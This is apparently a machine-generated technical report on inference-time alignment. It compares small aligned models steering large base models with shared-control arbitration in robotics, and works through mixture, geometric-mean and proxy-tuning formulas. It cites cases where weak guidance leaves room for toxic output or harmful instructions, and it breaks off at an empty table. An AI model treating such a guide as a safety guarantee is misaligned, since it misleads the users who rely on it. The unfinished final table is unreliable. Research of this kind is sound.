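# Arbitrating between a weak aligned policy and a capable unaligned one at inference

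## The problem of combining two policies

Inference-time alignment methods change how a language model behaves as it generates text, without retraining it. In one common version, a small model trained to follow instructions and avoid harm steers a much larger model that lacks this training. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, using two of Meta's 2023 Llama 2 models. The large model had 70 billion parameters and was trained only to predict text. When prompted with hateful statements, it produced toxic text 67.4% of the time. The small model had 7 billion parameters and Meta's further training for conversation. It produced toxic text 0.0% of the time but solved only 23.0% of a set of arithmetic word problems. When the small model steered the large one, they produced toxic text 0.0% of the time and solved 32.0% of the problems.

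In that experiment, the large model alone solved only 9.6% of the problems, fewer than the small one. Much of its skill does not show when it is simply asked a question. A 13-billion-parameter model from the same family, asked what a woman earns by selling the eggs left over after breakfast and baking, answered "$16" with no working. Under the small model's guidance, it worked through the sum (16 eggs, less 3, less 4, at $2 each) and reached $18. When Liu and colleagues trained two sizes directly on problems of this kind, the 70-billion-parameter model solved 67.9% and the 7-billion one 40.6%. The larger model was therefore more capable than its 9.6% suggested, and steering brought out some of that ability. Steering closed only about half the gap to Meta's own conversational version of the large model, which solved 51.8%.

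### How a language model generates text

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it takes in the prompt and everything generated so far, and gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit. A standard function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In the notation of Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning from a control vantage point*, a survey for control engineers, token *i* with logit *q* gets the probability

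$$p_i = \frac{e^{q_i}}{\sum_j e^{q_j}}$$

If only three tokens existed and their logits were 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The system then either draws a token at random with these probabilities or picks the most likely one (greedy decoding). It adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

*Collab* (2025), a paper on steering generation with several models, describes this in terms of reinforcement learning. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the model is a policy, which is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action. A robot's controller is also a policy, so robotics and language modeling can share mathematics.

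A base model is a language model that has only learned to predict text. Developers turn it into an aligned model by training it further, first on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answers people prefer. The small model, called the guide, has had this further training, but the large model it steers is still a base model.

Cost is usually the reason for not training the large model as well. *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) cites the reinforcement-learning stage for one open model with 405 billion parameters, which took 11,776 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors. Developers repeat such training for every size of every new model family. Sometimes the reason is instead that a company keeps its model's parameters private. It may still reveal some of the output probabilities, and Liu and colleagues adjusted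 GPT-3.5 using only the top five at each step.

A guide can also be reused with models newer than the one it was first paired with. Fei and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 guide on Gemma 2, a later family from Google, and the pair solved more word problems (65.3%) than the largest aligned Llama 2 did (48.5%). In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025), a 1-billion-parameter model steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model from a different developer, and the combination outperformed either model alone. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (2024) gives the same reason for using search methods, since one guiding signal can steer any number of large models without changing their parameters.

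The scheme assumes that alignment training mostly changes a small set of stylistic tokens, such as those that open an answer or begin step-by-step reasoning, while knowledge comes from pretraining. Fei and colleagues base this assumption on earlier findings. If it is right, a small aligned model can supply the style while a large unaligned one supplies the knowledge. The case for the scheme is much weaker in domains where alignment requires knowledge that the small model lacks.

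### A person and a robot arm

Roboticists have worked for longer on a similar arrangement, called shared control or shared autonomy, in which a system combines a user's input with a robot's autonomous actions to achieve what the user intends. Its central component is arbitration, the rule that decides how much each side determines the action at each moment. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) notes that too little autonomy leaves the user with a heavy workload, while too much weakens the user's sense of control.

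The standard formula comes from work at Carnegie Mellon University on teleoperation, where a person moves a robot arm from a distance. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, start from what each side lacks. The user understands the task, for instance that the arm should keep clear of a glass of water but need not worry about a box of tissues. The robot may lack this knowledge, so its policy might be wrong. But steering an arm through every motion by hand is slow and tiresome. Their proposal, policy blending, is

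$$\text{action} = (1-\alpha)\,U + \alpha P$$

where *U* is the user's input, *P* is the command from the robot's policy, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the user's command would move the hand left at 10 centimetres a second and the robot's would move it forward at the same speed. With α at 0.3, the hand moves left at 7 and forward at 3.

α need not be constant. Dragan and Srinivasa make it a function of the state, and many older designs then turn out to be special cases. In some, the robot takes over at a trigger point, such as a certain distance from the target, so α jumps to 1. In another, help grows with the probability of the predicted goal but stops at a ceiling, so the person never loses control. The choice matters a great deal. Du, Bowman and Zhang (2026), in *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control*, report 83% task success for people working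 unaided, 10% with a fixed equal blend and 92% with a rule that also took account of how reliable the robot's policy seemed. A bad rule can be far worse than no help.

In *SAPS*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the formula to a large pretrained robot model, blending a person's gamepad commands with those of a frozen model that turns camera images and written instructions into arm movements. On a real arm, the model alone succeeded in 8.3% of attempts and people alone in 34.5%, while the best of three arbitration rules reached 77.4%. As with the two Llama models, the combination did better than either one alone.

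The person corresponds to the guide, because both have the right aim but carry it out poorly. The robot's autonomy corresponds to the large model. A wrongly predicted goal corresponds to misalignment, because the arm reaches skilfully for the wrong bottle, much as the large model fluently extends a list of insults. The match between the person and the guide is the loosest. The person understands the task better than the robot does and is clumsy mainly because a joystick is a poor instrument. A small language model can be wrong about the subject itself, so its objections deserve less automatic trust than a person's.

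### Where the comparison breaks

Arm commands are continuous, so averaging two velocities gives a third velocity that the arm can execute. Tokens are discrete, and no token is halfway between "yes" and "no". A system can average two models' probabilities, but it must still choose one token. Within a single step, the blend therefore works as a weighted lottery under sampling, or as a weighted vote under greedy decoding. A small version of this problem occurs in robotics. Zhou and colleagues blend the six dimensions of the arm's motion but handle the gripper, which the user can only toggle, with a separate rule.

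People also adapt, unlike frozen models. Someone who watches the robot make a mistake may trust it less for the rest of the session, and the robot then has to predict the behaviour of a changed user. *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) lists this loop between prediction and user behaviour among the challenges for the field. A frozen guide always gives the same probabilities for the same text. The two models still react to each other's contributions, because both work from the same text so far.

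The robot in these systems tries to predict what the person wants. In *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (2012), it does so from the user's input, and its confidence in the prediction moderates the arbitration. *P* therefore depends on *U*. A large language model under guidance makes no explicit estimate of the guide's goal, and the guide influences its later predictions only through the words that end up in the text. This influence can still be strong. In one of Fei and colleagues' examples, a 70-billion-parameter base model gave a bare wrong answer without guidance. After the guide supplied a friendly opening and then "So, let's", the model reasoned step by step and answered correctly.

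Finally, a person sees the result of one action before taking the next. Zhou and colleagues' controllers ran 15 or 20 times a second while the user watched the arm, and a user who saw it heading for the wrong cup could pull it back. The guide also gets feedback, because it receives each new token, but that feedback is only text. A wrong dose in a medical answer looks like any other number until somebody acts on it. Ordinary generation also cannot take back a token, so any later correction has to come as further text.

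### Who has made the connection

No paper appears to have explicitly applied shared control to two language models during decoding, so the pairing of roles above is an analogy, not an established result. Several recent papers on either shared control or language-model decoding come close.

The closest work is Chan and Kao's *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (2026), which cites Dragan and Srinivasa and uses a robot model that generates movement as a language model generates text. Its tokens encode a short stretch of motion, with the coarse shape first and fine corrections later. When the user presses a direction key, software converts the direction into the same kind of tokens and inserts them, and the model completes the sequence. Inserting more tokens gives the user more control. The arm picked up the intended block in 38% of trials with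 one token and in all trials with two. Longer insertions made the movement less direct. The straight-line distance was 66% of the actual path with two tokens and 56% with six. This is an arbitration trade-off in a token-by-token system, although the tokens encode movement and a person does the steering.

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant to continue a program while the next stretch is predictable and to stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. Control passes between the model and the human within one document. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) propose shared-autonomy rules for when a language-model assistant should act, ask, seek permission or return control. These rules apply to whole actions, such as cancelling a meeting.

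Work on language models has meanwhile come to use some of the same vocabulary. *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes alignment as a "dynamic arbitration process" in which a small supervisor may intervene only when it is confident and the token carries real content. Its related-work discussion covers guided generation, inference-time alignment and measures of uncertainty in language models.

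### What α and "unaligned" mean

From here on, α means ceded authority, the weight of the capable policy, as in Dragan and Srinivasa's formula. At 0 the person or the guide decides alone, and at 1 the robot's autonomy or the large model does. Not all language-model papers use α this way. *To Intervene or Not* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) blends probabilities with α as the guide's weight, so a value of 0.7 in that paper is 0.3 in this report. The blend applies only where the base model's top probability falls below a threshold, 0.4 by default. Everywhere else the base model's choice stands, so α in this report's notation is effectively 1. Zhu and colleagues use α for a multiplier that sets how high a score must be before the guide may step in, which cannot be converted into a weight.

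Gan and colleagues call base models "unaligned models", and Fei and colleagues note that by alignment they mainly mean the ability to follow instructions, rather than conformity with human values in general. A model that is unaligned in this sense has no hostile purpose. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 produced toxic text after hateful statements because such text was a likely continuation, and it would have continued a recipe in the same way. Results on such models don't show what happens when the capable model has been trained towards an aim that conflicts with the guide's.

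Robotics can partly fill that gap, because an experimenter can make a skilled robot head for the wrong object and watch how people cope. But those people notice and adapt, so the measurements do not transfer directly to a frozen guide. Benchmark experiments use the actual pairs of language models and measure how much skill and good behaviour the combination keeps, though the base models are almost always unaligned only in the narrow sense. Theory is the most general of the three kinds of evidence, because a result about blending holds for any two policies that satisfy its assumptions, whether they move an arm or generate text. Experiments are still needed to find out how often real pairs satisfy those assumptions.

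## The mathematics of combining two policies

There are four common ways to combine two policies: average their commands, average their probabilities, multiply their probabilities, or switch between them. Dragan and Srinivasa's formula, $(1-\alpha)U + \alpha P$, averages commands, which suits robot arm velocities but not tokens. The other three work for any two policies that assign probabilities to the same set of actions.

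### Mixing, multiplying and switching

Suppose a user makes a harmful request and there are only three possible next tokens, which we call comply, refuse and hedge after the kind of answer each one begins. A large base model gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.10 and 0.20, in that order. A small aligned guide gives them 0.10, 0.70 and 0.20.

A mixture averages the two probabilities of each token *a*:

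$$p_{\text{mix}}(a) = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{guide}}(a) + \alpha\,p_{\text{large}}(a)$$

With α = 0.5, the mixture is (0.40, 0.40, 0.20). Sampling from a mixture is equivalent to choosing one model at random at each step, with probabilities equal to the mixture weights, and sampling the token from that model.

A weighted geometric mean multiplies the probabilities, with the weights as exponents:

$$p_{\text{geo}}(a) = \frac{p_{\text{guide}}(a)^{1-\alpha}\;p_{\text{large}}(a)^{\alpha}}{Z}$$

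*Z* is the sum of the numerator over all tokens, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. With equal weights, the numerators are 0.265, 0.265 and 0.200, which sum to 0.729, so the result is about (0.36, 0.36, 0.27). A probability is the exponential of a logit, up to a constant factor, so multiplying probabilities is equivalent to adding logits. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo et al., 2024) proves this equivalence for a model and its aligned version. So in practice, a program only has to compute the weighted sum of the two models' logits and apply softmax.

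When two models disagree about whether to comply, multiplying their distributions makes an evasive answer more likely. Hedge rises from 0.20 to 0.27, although neither model gave it more than 0.20. The geometric mean of two unequal numbers is smaller than their average, so comply and refuse, on which the models disagree, each fall to 0.265, compared with 0.40 in the mixture. Hedge, on which they agree, stays at 0.20. The total, *Z*, is then below 1, and dividing by it scales every token up. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows that *Z* never exceeds 1 for a geometric mean, so this scaling happens whenever the two distributions differ.

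A switch gives the whole step to one policy, so α is either 0 or 1, depending on some test. Suppose the guide takes over when the large model's top probability is below 0.4, the default threshold in Gan and colleagues' method. Here that probability is 0.70, so the large model keeps control and will probably comply. With a threshold of 0.75, the guide would take over and probably refuse.

### Averaging commands as a product of distributions

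In robotics, averaging two commands is a kind of multiplication, although it looks like a mixture. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (Trautman, 2015) proved this for a person and an autonomous system that jointly steer a vehicle, such as a powered wheelchair, through a crowd.

Trautman's Theorem 4.1 uses two bell curves, or Gaussian distributions. One is centred on the user's command *U* and has variance γ, which sets how far the robot may depart from what the user asked for. The other is centred on the autonomy's preferred command *P* and has variance σ<sub>R</sub>, which describes how quickly actions get worse as they move away from *P*. The shared command is the most probable action under the product of the two curves. The logarithm of that product is, up to a constant,

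$$-\frac{(a-U)^2}{2\gamma} - \frac{(a-P)^2}{2\sigma_R}$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$a^* = \frac{\sigma_R}{\sigma_R+\gamma}\,U + \frac{\gamma}{\sigma_R+\gamma}\,P$$

This is the blending formula with $\alpha = \gamma/(\sigma_R+\gamma)$. For instance, variances of 3 around the user's command and 7 around the robot's give α = 0.3. If the robot's curve narrows, so that only actions close to *P* are good, α rises towards 1.

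To get this result, Trautman takes the joystick input at face value and replaces the autonomy's distribution with a single Gaussian fitted at one of its peaks (Laplace's approximation). The real distribution may have several peaks, for instance one for passing a pedestrian on the left and one for passing on the right, and Trautman proves that plain averaging is then no longer optimal in general. The theorem also doesn't determine which α is right, because γ is a setting for how tightly the robot must follow the user, and some pair of variances will reproduce any α between 0 and 1. It only identifies the assumption behind a chosen α. Trautman ran no experiments.

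Razafindralambo and colleagues compare the mixture and the geometric mean of two Gaussians with variance 1, centred at −2.5 and 2.5. The mixture has two peaks, and the midpoint is less than a tenth as probable as either peak. The geometric mean is a single Gaussian centred on the midpoint. The average of many draws from the mixture is also the midpoint, but a robot executes one command at a time, and a command drawn from the mixture would usually lie near one of the two centres. When two Gaussians have equal variances and centres $U$ and $P$, their weighted geometric mean peaks at exactly $(1-\alpha)U + \alpha P$. So α means the same thing in a blend of arm commands as in a weighted sum of logits, which is the best mathematical reason for comparing the two fields.

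Multiplication also gives more influence to whichever policy is more certain, meaning the one with the smaller variance if the policies are Gaussian, or the larger gaps between logits if they are language models. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of one forecaster who assigns two outcomes the probabilities (0.001, 0.999) and another who assigns (0.5, 0.5). Their equal geometric mean is about (0.03, 0.97), while simple averaging gives about (0.25, 0.75). If either policy assigns a token zero probability, the product is zero, so a guide can veto a harmful token. But a base model that is almost certain of a harmful continuation will outweigh a guide that is uncertain. A mixture allows no veto. With α at 0.5, comply keeps a probability of at least 0.35, half of the large model's 0.70, even if the guide assigns it zero.

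### Which compromise each rule makes

Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a)\,\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of *p* from *q* is the average, over actions drawn from *p*, of the logarithm of the action's probability under *p* divided by its probability under *q*. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it is large when actions that are common under *p* are very rare under *q*. Swapping *p* and *q* generally changes the value. If the guide's own base version, before alignment, gave the three tokens probabilities of (0.50, 0.30, 0.20), the divergence of the guide from its base would be 0.43, and that of the base from the guide would be 0.55.

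The mixture and the geometric mean both minimise a weighted sum of KL divergences, but in opposite directions. The mixture is the distribution *q* that minimises the sum of $\mathrm{KL}(p_k\,\|\,q)$ over the two policies, so it has to cover everything that either policy does. The geometric mean minimises the sum of $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_k)$, so it has to avoid whatever either policy avoids. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) has a short proof of the second result. The weighted sum equals $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_{\text{geo}}) - \log Z$, and since *Z* does not depend on *q*, the minimum comes when *q* is the geometric mean itself. (Papers disagree about which direction to call "forward", so the formulas are safer than the names.)

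Covering everything that either policy does is a poor property for alignment, because it includes the harm. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* that if a system picks one model at random to write the whole answer, its expected accuracy is the weighted average of the models' accuracies, so it can never exceed that of the better model. Harm averages in the same way. An equal mixture of the small aligned Llama 2 model, with a toxicity rate of 0.0%, and the 70-billion-parameter base model, with a rate of 67.4%, would write toxic text 33.7% of the time. This calculation is exact only when one model writes the whole answer. A mixture that picks a model again at every token can do better or worse, because each model then continues text that the other has partly written.

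Multiplication has no such ceiling. In Chan and colleagues' experiments, rules that favour agreement, including the product, generally did better than averaging probabilities. But those experiments combined instruction-trained models, or one such model under two prompts. They are evidence for multiplying roughly equal models, and pairing a weak guide with a strong base model is a harder case.

### Proxy tuning and emulated fine-tuning

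Multiplying the guide's probabilities by the large model's can penalise a token for the wrong reason. The guide may give a token a low probability because alignment training discouraged it, or simply because a small model has hardly ever seen the word, and a geometric mean penalises the token in both cases. To correct this, we can add the small base model from which the guide was made and use only the difference between the two small models. The effects of any gaps in knowledge they share then roughly cancel.

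Liu and colleagues call this method proxy tuning, and it produced the Llama 2 results at the start of this report. They built on earlier work that adds the logits of an "expert" model and subtracts those of an "anti-expert". *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) derives the same formula from reinforcement-learning theory and calls it emulated fine-tuning.

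Their derivation treats alignment training as the search for a policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* a complete answer and *r* a reward, meaning a score for how good the answer is. π<sub>ref</sub> is the model before this training, and β sets the penalty for moving away from it. Without the penalty, a model tends to drift into text that scores well and reads badly. The policy that maximises this expression is

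$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

To see why, let *Z*(*x*) be the sum of the right-hand side over all possible answers. The objective then equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta\log Z(x)$. The last term doesn't depend on π, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens when π equals π\*. The best aligned model is therefore the original model with each answer's probability scaled up or down by its exponentiated reward.

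Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models:

$$\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} = \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \log Z(x)$$

The term log *Z*(*x*) is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it disappears on normalising. Anyone who has a small aligned model and its base version can thus read off the reward without ever having seen it. As Mitchell and colleagues point out, this works for any fine-tuned model, even one that nobody trained by reinforcement learning, because some reward always exists for which that model is the optimum. Up to here the derivation is only bookkeeping. The real assumption comes with the next step, which applies the small pair's reward to the large base model:

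$$\pi(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{large}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{small-aligned}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{small-base}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta'}$$

The system adds β′ times the difference between the small models' logits to the large model's logits. Standard proxy tuning sets β′ to 1.

In the three-token example, the small base model's probabilities for comply, refuse and hedge are (0.50, 0.30, 0.20), and the guide's are (0.10, 0.70, 0.20). Alignment multiplied comply by 0.2 and refuse by 2.33, and left hedge unchanged. Applying these factors to the large model's (0.70, 0.10, 0.20) gives 0.14, 0.233 and 0.20. These sum to 0.573, so the final probabilities are about (0.24, 0.41, 0.35). Alignment reduced the small model's odds of complying rather than refusing from 5:3 to 1:7, a factor of almost 12. Reducing the large model's odds by the same factor takes them from 7:1 to 0.6:1. Proxy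 tuning therefore puts refuse ahead of comply, whereas the mixture and the geometric mean both left them tied.

Hedge gains again, this time from 0.20 to 0.35, though alignment did nothing to promote it. Comply lost 0.56 before normalising and refuse gained only 0.13, because a factor of 2.33 does little for a token that starts at 0.10. Much of the freed probability goes to hedge. How much depends on β′:

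| β′ | comply | refuse | hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.26 |

Hedging is most likely at moderate strength and gives way to refusal as the guidance gets stronger.

Liu, Guo and colleagues combine a model with its own aligned version and prove that raising the ratio to the power λ gives the optimum for a penalty of β/λ, so doubling the exponent imitates training with half the penalty. They asked a 7-billion-parameter model how to make a fake credit card. With λ at 0 it gave steps, at 1 it warned against the idea, and at 10 it still warned but ran words together and lost coherence. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) found that setting λ to 2 raised a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate on a chat benchmark to 36.5%, compared with 25.2% for its ordinary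 aligned version, but lowered the rate for a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family from 8.4% to 4.5%.

β′ is not the same as α. Only when the small base model and the large model are one and the same does the formula become a weighted geometric mean, with α equal to 1 − β′. In general there are three models, and two sensible dials. β′ runs from the large model alone, at 0, to proxy tuning, at 1. Liu and colleagues also note that one can regroup the sum as the guide's logits plus the difference between the large and small base models, which reads as a small aligned model receiving the benefit of larger-scale pretraining. A weight on that difference runs from the guide alone, at 0, to proxy tuning, at 1. At no setting between 0 and 1 does this second dial hand over full control to the large model. That makes it the more cautious of the two.

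Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the division of labour with the question of where Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small base model gives high probability to his birth year and to two cities. The small aligned model has learned to answer with a place, but not which city is right, so the ratio of its probabilities to the small base model's favours places over years. The large base model gives the right city more probability than the wrong one but does not reliably answer the question asked. Combining its probabilities with the ratio gives the right city.

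### Whether the small pair's difference transfers

The substitution is right only if alignment would have changed the large model as it changed the small one. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* states this assumption in terms of logits, with the unknown difference between the large model's tuned and untuned logits approximately equal to the known difference for the small pair. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) offers some general support, finding that changes in training data usually affect small and large models similarly, even when the large model used 175 times as much compute. But it also found settings in which a much smaller model's predictions did not correlate well with the large model's.

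*CPT* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to steer the 13-billion-parameter one on six tasks. The method helped on five tasks but clearly failed on the sixth, a set of difficult science questions. Fine-tuning raised the small model's accuracy on these questions from 43.1% to 47.2%, but adding the shift from that fine-tuning to the large model lowered the large model's accuracy from 53.9% to 50.2%. Fine-tuning the large model directly raised its accuracy to 66.2%. Evidently, a shift that corrects a small model's mistakes can harm a larger model that wasn't making them.

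He and colleagues attribute part of the problem to training the guide alone and then using it in a sum of three models. Their method, consistent proxy tuning, computes the training loss on the combined output, so that the guide learns what the large model lacks. Accuracy on the science questions rose to 55.9%, slightly above the untuned large model but still far below direct tuning. The method also requires running the large model during training, and it fits the guide to that model, which makes the guide less convenient to reuse with others. *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (2025) warns that weighting the large model too heavily during such training lets the guide absorb that model's noise, and recommends using the same weight in training and at inference.

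Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, met the same problem when they used a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to guide a 32-billion-parameter model. They trained the guide further on mathematics problems that one model had solved and the other had not. This improved the pair's results in mathematics by a relative 3.7%, but did not improve them in coding.

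Division also causes a numerical problem. If the small base model gives a token a probability of 0.00001 and the large model gives it 0.001, the guide's score for that token is multiplied by 100, although the small model's estimate may be little more than noise. Mitchell and colleagues tried switching off the adjustment for tokens to which the guide gave a low probability. Factual errors per answer fell from 0.300 to 0.289 with a lenient cut-off but rose to 0.352 with a stricter one, so for those models either the problem was minor or this remedy doesn't solve it.

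### From whole answers to single tokens

The derivation above is for complete answers, and its normalising constant is a sum over every answer the model could give, which is too many to compute. Proxy tuning and emulated fine-tuning therefore apply the ratio to each token and normalise at each step, which in general gives a different distribution.

Multiplying probabilities token by token can give very different results from multiplying the probabilities of whole completions, as Chan and colleagues show. They gave GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and multiplied the resulting probabilities to look for physicists who were also authors. They then compared the scores with those from a prompt that asked for both at once. The correlation was 0.958 when they multiplied the probabilities of whole completions and 0.090 when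 they multiplied token by token. The token-by-token product gave too much weight to "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan". Words such as "a" are likely after either prompt, so each step favours them, even when they don't lead to the name of a physicist who was also an author. The same effect raised "hedge" in the three-token example, but here it is repeated at every step.

Proxy tuning is in a better position than this, because its ratios take some account of the future. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q\**, analyse alignment training token by token and show that, for an optimal policy,

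$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} = r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

where *s* is the text so far, *s*′ is the text with token *a* added, and *V*\* is the value of a text: the future reward to expect from it, less the penalty for moving away from the reference model. A token that opens a harmful answer therefore gets a low ratio at once, before any harm appears. For the small pair, token-by-token sampling is exact. But *V*\* depends on how the reference model would continue, and a small model's continuations differ from a large one's.

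In an invented example, an answer opens with "Sure" or "Sorry", and "Sorry" always leads to something harmless. After "Sure", the small base model writes something harmful 10% of the time, because it usually lacks the ability, and the large one does so 90% of the time. Suppose the reward cuts the weight of a harmful answer to a hundredth and leaves harmless ones unchanged. Ideal training scales each opening by the average weight of the answers that follow it. For "Sure", that is 0.90 in the small model and 0.11 in the large one. If the large base model says "Sure" 80% of the time, ideal training would reduce this to 30%, but the small pair's ratio only reduces it to 78%. The ratio corrects much of this error at later tokens, because it still lowers the probability of harmful text once the harmful part begins. Even so, 6.5% of answers are harmful, compared with 2.5% under ideal training. The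 error is largest where the large model can do something dangerous that the small one can't.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Liu, Guo and colleagues found that token-by-token combination behaved much like a model retrained with the corresponding penalty, which suggests the approximation is often good. But their two models were the same size and one was trained from the other, so the models' continuations were probably more alike than those of a small guide and a large base model. A system can get closer to the whole-answer distribution with more computation. Chan and colleagues use sequential Monte Carlo, which writes several partial answers in parallel, weights each by how well it fits the intended combination, and periodically replaces poor ones with copies of good ones. As the number of parallel answers grows, the result approaches the exact distribution over whole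 answers.

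## How blending fails and why it can oscillate

A compromise between two good actions can be a bad action. Suppose an obstacle blocks a corridor from −1 to 1 metre, measured from the centre line. The person steers to −2 to pass it on the left, and the robot steers to +2 to pass it on the right. Both routes are safe, but equal blending steers to 0, into the obstacle. If α is the robot's weight, the vehicle heads for −2 + 4α, so it collides whenever α is between 0.25 and 0.75. Below that range the person has nearly full control, and above it the robot overrides the person's safe choice.

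### Trautman's theorem

Trautman derived the blending formula from two bell curves and proved in the same paper (Theorem 6.1) that linear blending is suboptimal if either the person's likely paths or the robot's good paths form a distribution with more than one peak. Suboptimal here means falling short of the best joint score for safety, efficiency and agreement between the person and the robot.

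The proof represents each distribution as a weighted sum of Gaussians, one for each available path, and multiplies the two sums by a term that rewards agreement. Linear blending keeps only the largest component from each distribution and averages the two. If each distribution has a single component, the average is the best choice. Otherwise, the best joint choice may use a component that blending discarded.

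In the corridor, suppose the robot slightly prefers the right, with weights of 0.6 for right and 0.4 for left, while the person wants to go left. Trautman's agreement term multiplies the weight of each of the robot's options by $e^{-d^2/2v}$, where *d* is the distance from the person's path and *v* is the tolerance for disagreement plus the variance of the robot's option. The right-hand route is 4 metres from the person's path, so with *v* = 2 its weight falls from 0.6 to 0.011. The left-hand route keeps its weight of 0.4, which is now 36 times larger, so the robot passes on the left without anyone having to tune α.

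The theorem holds for any definition of agreement, but it doesn't measure how much worse blending is or how often the problem arises. It is also worded a little too strongly, since Trautman concedes that blending remains optimal when the two largest components lie close together. Trautman ran no experiments and leaves open whether the alternative works in practice.

A rule that vetoes dangerous commands would not help in the corridor, because neither command is dangerous on its own. The system would have to check the blended command, and rejecting that leaves the vehicle standing still. In *Breaking the Human-Robot Deadlock*, Trautman (2017) describes freezing and colliding as the only two outcomes when the person and the robot choose opposite sides. He proposes combining the two full distributions instead of one sample from each.

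Vetoes can also backfire. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (Trautman, 2016) describes a thought experiment in which a crowd is waiting for a lift. The operator hears that the lift is coming, knows that the crowd will soon clear, and directs the robot straight ahead. The robot's safeguard rejects the command because people are still in the way. The robot moves towards the wall instead and gets caught between the wall and the people boarding the lift.

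In *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation*, Maeda (2022) simulated a robot following a previously recorded path that now ran into an obstacle. A scripted operator pushed the robot away whenever the obstacle came close. The highest fixed α that avoided a collision was 0.1 with the obstacle in one position and 0.6 with it in another, so tuning α on the second scene would have caused collisions in the first. Oh, Wu and colleagues (2020) also warn in *Natural Gradient Shared Control* that a blended action may be worse than following either policy, and that users may fight unwanted assistance.

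### Mixed plans in text

Some robots also have discrete commands. In *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control*, Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2019) point out that no command on a grid is the average of "up" and "right". They give every command one probability from the human and one from the autonomous controller, then mix the two, as a language-model mixture does with tokens. The weights vary by location, so the controller can get more weight where a wheelchair might hit a moving vacuum cleaner.

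Their method also avoids unsafe compromises. It first computes a blended strategy that satisfies the safety requirement while staying as close as possible to the person's behaviour, then derives what the autonomy must contribute. This requires a complete model of the environment and a good model of the person. They estimate that 1,060 demonstrations would keep the error in the predicted chance of success within 0.05, with 99% confidence. Nobody has a comparable model of every text a language model might write.

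A sampled token is never an average of two others, so the corridor failure cannot happen within a single step of text generation. It can return over a sequence. Suppose the guide plans to refuse a request and the large model plans to give instructions, and each keeps to its own plan whatever the text already contains. Since a mixture in effect picks one model at random for each token, the chance that *n* tokens all follow one plan is

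$$\alpha^n + (1-\alpha)^n$$

For α = 0.5 and *n* = 10, this is about 0.2%. The rest of the time, the text jumps between a refusal and a set of instructions.

Real language models take account of the text so far. Let *s* be the probability that a model continues whichever plan the latest token belongs to, and suppose that otherwise it returns to its own plan. Text that starts on the large model's plan then stays on it at each further token with probability *s* + (1 − *s*)α. The chance that all *n* tokens follow one plan becomes

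$$\alpha\,[s+(1-s)\alpha]^{\,n-1} + (1-\alpha)\,[s+(1-s)(1-\alpha)]^{\,n-1}$$

At *s* = 0 this reduces to the previous formula, and at *s* = 1 it equals 1. With α = 0.5, it gives:

| *s* | 10 tokens on one plan | 100 tokens on one plan | Average run on one plan |
|---|---|---|---|
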